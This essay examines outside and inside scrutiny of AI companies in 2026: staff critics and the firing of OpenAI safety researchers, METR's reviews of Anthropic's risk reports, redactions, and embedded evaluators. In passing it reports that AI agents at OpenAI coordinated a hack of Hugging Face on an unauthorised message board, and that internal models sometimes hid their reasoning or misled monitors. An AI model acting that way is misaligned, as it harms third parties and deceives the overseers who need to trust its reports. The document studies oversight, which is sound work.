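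METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Google took part, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Its participation shows some openness to outside critics, but isn't evidence of how it treats internal ones.

### Critics without an official role

Employees also criticise their companies without being asked. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported on an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, joined by one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and wanted protection for people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. About half signed anonymously, which suggests some feared the consequences.

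Others wait until they leave to object. According to Windows Central, which relayed a report by WIRED, the economist Tom Cunningham told his OpenAI colleagues in a farewell message that their research team was becoming "a de facto advocacy arm". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, dismissed such complaints in an internal memo. An agenda red team is meant to criticise the direction of research, as Cunningham did, but he was leaving and would not be there to pursue his criticism.

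### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI let METR investigate on its premises. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

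OpenAI later fired both men, along with Wang. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on October 1, reported an allegation that the three had passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation. The three responded a week later in social media posts and a joint letter, as Forlini (2026) described in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | The researcher's account |
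|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact for METR; research on monitoring models' written reasoning | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, which he says was his job |
| Wang | Co-led the safety cases programme | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email; she had received access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
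| Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor | He coordinated with board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

OpenAI said in a public statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) relays more of the company's account from TechCrunch. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. An internal memo praised the researchers' work and denied retaliation, saying, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies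 the researchers had broken. In its reply to Forlini, it did not link the dismissals to METR, although Korbak says he heard that this was the reason.

Much of the dispute is about what the rules allowed. The researchers deny leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI models that were harder to monitor, but they do not deny sharing material with outsiders. They say they believed this was part of their jobs, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the Hugging Face investigation was going on. OpenAI says the policies are clear. An outsider would need to see the policies and the messages to judge, and no independent reviewer is known to have seen them.

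OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little, since a full explanation could reveal the information it wanted to protect. The timing is also weak evidence of retaliation. All three had publicly raised safety concerns or called for slower development in September, according to CNBC, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. But many colleagues had similar concerns. Their letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing" AI development.

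Even justified dismissals could discourage other critics. Staff learned that colleagues who worked closely with outsiders had lost their jobs, but not exactly what those colleagues had done wrong. Cautious employees might then avoid even permitted conversations, so outside reviewers would learn less. Korbak and colleagues say this fear has already spread, though they are not neutral. They asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In its memo, the company agreed with their broader recommendations, including placing outside safety auditors inside the company.

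The protection requested in 2024 was for employees who go public after other channels fail. It would not have settled this case, because Korbak says he was talking to a reviewer OpenAI itself had brought in.

### Doubts about the strongest models

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives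 no longer understood how serious the risks were.

The number of sources makes it fairly clear that the debate is real, but it doesn't show how common the doubts are, because worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter and some of the sources work outside the two companies. The petition is better evidence of widespread concern at OpenAI, although people can favour slower development without thinking that a particular model is unsafe to release.

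OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It mentioned delaying the early training of a recent model to improve security, but nothing links that delay to the stress-testing team. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that employees have these doubts.

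Hubinger expressed a similar worry under his own name in September, when he wrote that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." He was quoting an essay on the subject by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so he was not defying his boss. Mills calls Hubinger the company's alignment lead. If that is accurate and he still runs the stress-testing team, he is responsible both for Anthropic's alignment work and for finding fault with it.

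Leaders can agree with such a warning and still go ahead. Anthropic's policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. An internal red team could prove that a model is dangerous without refuting this argument, which depends on what rivals would do. When the argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires the board and the Trust to approve the risk report. The trustees would then have to judge Anthropic's competitors, whose strongest models and plans are also secret.

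## Outside reviewers with confidential access to AI companies

Anthropic's trustees cannot see what rival companies are building, but an outside reviewer might, because several companies can give the same reviewer access. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one larger investigation of the company. Over that time it saw increasing amounts of Anthropic's private information, and more of what it saw remained hidden from the public.

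| Published | Subject | What METR could see | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions; written and spoken answers to its questions | Some passages of Anthropic's report |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Five passages of the report |
| May 2026 | Risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research | The report, a private supplement and material from the March review | The supplement |
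| October 20, 2026 | Misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal report only | Nothing that METR wrote |
| November 5, 2026 | Risk from automated research | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Details that METR could describe only in general terms |
| November 5, 2026 | How much Anthropic's research is speeding up | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

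### Reviewing the company's own argument

Anthropic makes the argument and chooses the evidence in its risk reports, and METR then reviews them for faults. The first report made a claim about two released models and future ones within a stated range. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR asked for further evidence and received it. In its summary of the review, METR (2025) concluded that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately.

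Ordinary readers could not have checked either point. A blacked-out passage might explain how to bypass a safeguard or contain a test result that embarrasses the company. Someone who has read both versions can tell readers which it is without repeating the contents, but readers then rely on METR's judgment of what the public needs to know.

In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and explained how they differed. One covered the version dated February 11, and the other covered a version METR received on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

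Publishing both reviews keeps a record of objections that the company has since addressed. A reviewer who comments only on the corrected report makes the first attempt look better than it was and her own work look less useful.

METR's harshest review came in May. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) thought the survey was very weak evidence because too few people had answered, the questions allowed only coarse answers, and METR had found in its own research that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

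A small survey can easily miss a minority who know something important. If a company asked 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their job, and all 20 said no, up to about 14% of the staff might still say yes. Those employees might be the ones whose work is easiest to automate.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered whether the model could take over research completely, but a model may also make researchers much faster without being able to replace any of them. Dangerous systems could then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

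METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had happened since Anthropic released the model. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. According to METR (2026), the private material included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster research, and details of how Anthropic had followed up the survey. This material did not make up for the report's weaknesses, but the evidence since the model's release did. No such evidence exists for a model that a company uses only internally, so a weak risk report about one is more worrying.

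The review seems to have had some effect on the report. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version, and published a second review of the changes it expected. It also recommended a larger survey and other kinds of evidence that would give an earlier warning. Its largest investigation later that year was about how much AI speeds up research before it replaces researchers, the question METR had accused Anthropic of missing.

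### A veto that Anthropic did not use

On October 20, 2026, METR published a shorter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers one section of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or prevented its publication, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions.

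According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic therefore allowed METR to publish criticism that it had the power to stop.

If a company has never vetoed the publication of a review, outsiders still learn little about when it would. Suppose one company would block any review that called its models dangerous, and another would never block anything. As long as their reviewers find the risk low, both companies publish every review, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Even an unused veto may lead a reviewer to soften her report, because she wants it to be published.

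METR had better terms for the work it published in November. Anthropic could still redact any information that was not already public, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This solves part of the problem of silence in the formal models, because readers who would otherwise trust a report that looked complete can at least be less confident when they know important evidence is missing.

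### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked at Anthropic to investigate for themselves how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. That amounts to a little over half a year's work for one person. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use.

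METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgment to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it was apparently not unanimous.

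The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the lower estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Only the first explanation would mean that the speed-up is partly an illusion.

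METR's access did add evidence that outsiders could not have found. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader who looks only at Anthropic's released models can argue that there was one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks scores from unreleased models make that argument untenable. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

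*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help.

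Lorica adds that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. He also doubts how far the findings apply to complex real-world work, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The tasks that decide whether a research agenda succeeds, such as choosing a problem, seldom have clear answers.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2," while in the version METR read, it put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

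METR used the private figures to calculate the research speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Critics with only the public report could have argued for months about whether the research had sped up by 20% or by 90%, while METR could see the company's estimate and its uncertainty by reading the private report. Anthropic also deserves some credit, since it gave METR that report and could have redacted the comparison.

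The difference affected METR's verdict on risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted by Mowshowitz. She wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' investigation and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

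The company decides whether to act on such a warning. METR can say that a threshold has probably been crossed, but Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides what to do once it is crossed.

### The evidence that readers did not get

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

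Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If faster AI development is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive has argued, then publishing the methods that made Anthropic faster could increase the danger. In 2018, MIRI gave much the same reason for its secrecy. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for commercial advantage.

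METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Another economist or AI researcher might have reached a different answer from the same data, but outsiders can't check. If a single measurement had settled the question, the redactions would have mattered little to readers who trusted METR to report it honestly.

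The published benchmark scores cannot fill the gap, because they are compatible with both almost no speed-up and a nearly threefold one. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has stronger evidence it was not allowed to publish. If he is right, refuting the public evidence would not refute METR's reasons for its conclusion, which makes useful public criticism very difficult. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take largely on trust one of METR's most important findings, that nothing obvious would stop research from speeding up further.

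Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them so that the investigation could happen. He also supported a call for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A UK committee has asked for the unredacted report. Legislators could read it in confidence, so Anthropic could comply without helping its rivals. But they would need expert advisers who were free to disagree with METR, because otherwise they would only be reading a longer version of METR's judgment.

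### A check on how Anthropic uses its computing power

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this check. Of everything METR planned to do at Anthropic, it came closest to reviewing a research agenda, because what a company uses its computing power for shows which problems it thinks are worth solving. The risk reports and the speed-up study instead cover how dangerous Anthropic's work is or how fast it is going.

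The figure would have been useful even without a standard to judge it by. Suppose a company says safety is its first concern, and a reviewer finds that safety research gets 3% of its computing power. The company might have a good explanation, since some safety research needs very little computing power. But it would have to give that explanation, and the reviewer could check a year later whether the share had changed.

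The check could also have been misleading, because training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more profitable. A company could raise its reported safety share by relabelling work it already does. To catch this, METR would have needed to look at individual projects, not just a total. Even then, it would have learned how much effort Anthropic devotes to safety, but not whether that effort goes to the right problems.

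Anthropic regards information about its computing power as commercially sensitive, which may be why the check did not go ahead, although a competitor would probably learn very little from a rounded percentage. Whatever the reason, Anthropic could decide which questions its reviewer answered. NNSA and Congress had the same power when they set the questions for JASON's warhead review.

### Reviewers who work inside the companies

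In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started giving this access to a METR team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, said the team had six people, who could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. According to the same report, Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the team's risk analysis.

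The new access is considerably better than the terms of the review that METR published five days after the announcement. Those terms were agreed before the announcement, and the eleven-week investigation began two months earlier, so the review is a poor guide to what METR can find out with the new access.

Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems about as well as its own staff do, and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Evaluators with different backgrounds are less likely to miss the same problems, provided each sees enough to form its own opinion.

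OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help to validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR had already tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Updates* say that it found new weaknesses in each.

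A reviewer such as METR, with access to two rival companies, can compare them, which neither company's staff can do. If one company has solved a safety problem that the other is still working on, METR may be the only organisation that knows. But if the solution is confidential, METR cannot pass it on. It could publish the general lesson or ask the first company to release the method, but if the company refused, METR would have to keep the method secret.

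Such a reviewer is also an attractive target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible computers. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. A company that admits outside evaluators has to trust their employer's security as well as their discretion, so it has a legitimate reason to limit what they can take away.

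### How independent METR is

METR avoids the conflict of interest that was most harmful in Gujarat, because the companies it reviews do not pay it. It relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. It is therefore unlikely to soften a report to secure future work.

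METR does accept large amounts of free tokens, meaning free use of the companies' models. At Anthropic it used them mostly to analyse data. It also uses them in its wider research, so losing them would hurt, though with $71 million in new commitments METR could presumably buy some.

Access is harder to replace than funding, because no donor can buy access to an unreleased model. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes a company. The record so far is fairly reassuring. In May METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and by August METR staff were working inside the company. But in at least four of its five reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low. Neither METR nor the companies know what would happen if METR judged a model too dangerous to use, which is when its independence would matter most.

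Personal ties are harder to measure. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit someone they have dated or lived with.

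People also move between the organisations. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer. An offer could make a reviewer friendlier to the company that made it, but declining it at least shows that she does not badly want to work there. Others have left AI companies for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he would soon join METR. Tom Cunningham, the economist who criticised OpenAI's research team as he left, also works there.

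Such recruits know where to look for problems, and Benton does not sound like a lenient reviewer. He thinks AI companies are on course to impose unprecedented risk on society, and that competition pushes all of them to invest too little in safety. When an organisation that hires people with these views agrees that an AI model's risk is low, that is stronger evidence than agreement from an industry association would be, for the reason given in Calvert's model.

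The ties may harm the choice of questions more than the verdicts. Benton and his former colleagues agree that AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves and escape human control, and METR exists to study that danger. A reviewer who thought the danger remote, or who thought that Anthropic's approach to alignment could never work, would probably have asked different questions. Longino's argument for critics from outside a community therefore applies here even if everyone at METR is fair.

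### Staff and authority

Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take away. He suspects that the suggestion that METR's presence would be a meaningful check is an attempt to escape oversight. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because a bank cannot dismiss a supervisor whose report it dislikes, while Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

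The objection about staff is weakening, since METR has raised a lot of money and six evaluators can do more than two and a half. But the evaluators still face a company whose AI agents produce far more work than any human team could read, so they have to rely on samples and on employees who tell them where to look. This is one reason OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact worried other reviewers' potential sources.

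Gyges is right about authority, but a reviewer without formal power can still embarrass a company. If Anthropic ended METR's access just after a critical report, journalists and legislators would notice, much as they did when nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned. The threat works only if METR is allowed to say publicly that it has lost access and why. It would be weaker if a company let the arrangement lapse quietly or restricted it gradually. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step toward verifiable promises to slow down. A government could make that step more reliable by legally requiring access, so that companies could not withdraw it.

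### Publishing the evidence

Cotra thinks the debate about verification wrongly starts from the safety claims companies have already made. Those claims don't cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, so an auditor who confirms them achieves little. She would like outside investigators to work more like scientists by forming their own hypotheses about risk, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of their evidence as they can.

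Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could look at the evidence and judge hard scientific questions for themselves. Cotra's example is METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code METR had used. She thought a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as her own.

She wrote that in September. The November study of Anthropic fell well short of her standard, because readers can't interpret the findings as well as METR can without most of the best evidence. But the other investigation concerned an attack on another company, a past event that many people already knew about, while the November study concerned the speed of Anthropic's research, which depends on methods that competitors would like to copy. Cotra accepts that investigators have to allow redactions to protect intellectual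 property, and that perfect transparency is impossible.

The sharpest disagreement is about what other companies should learn. Cotra wants companies to see each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them and find out whether they work. Rivals find it hard to share that detail privately, so somebody would have to publish it. But Anthropic removes details because other developers could use them.

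Both could get some of what they want if redactions distinguished between kinds of information. A description of how a company checks its agents for deception would mostly help rivals make their own AI safer, while details of its training methods would mostly speed up their development. Some evidence would do both, and the company is not a neutral judge of how to classify it. METR could make that judgment more credible by giving the reason for each redaction and saying whether it agreed, as it did in general terms for the 2025 report.
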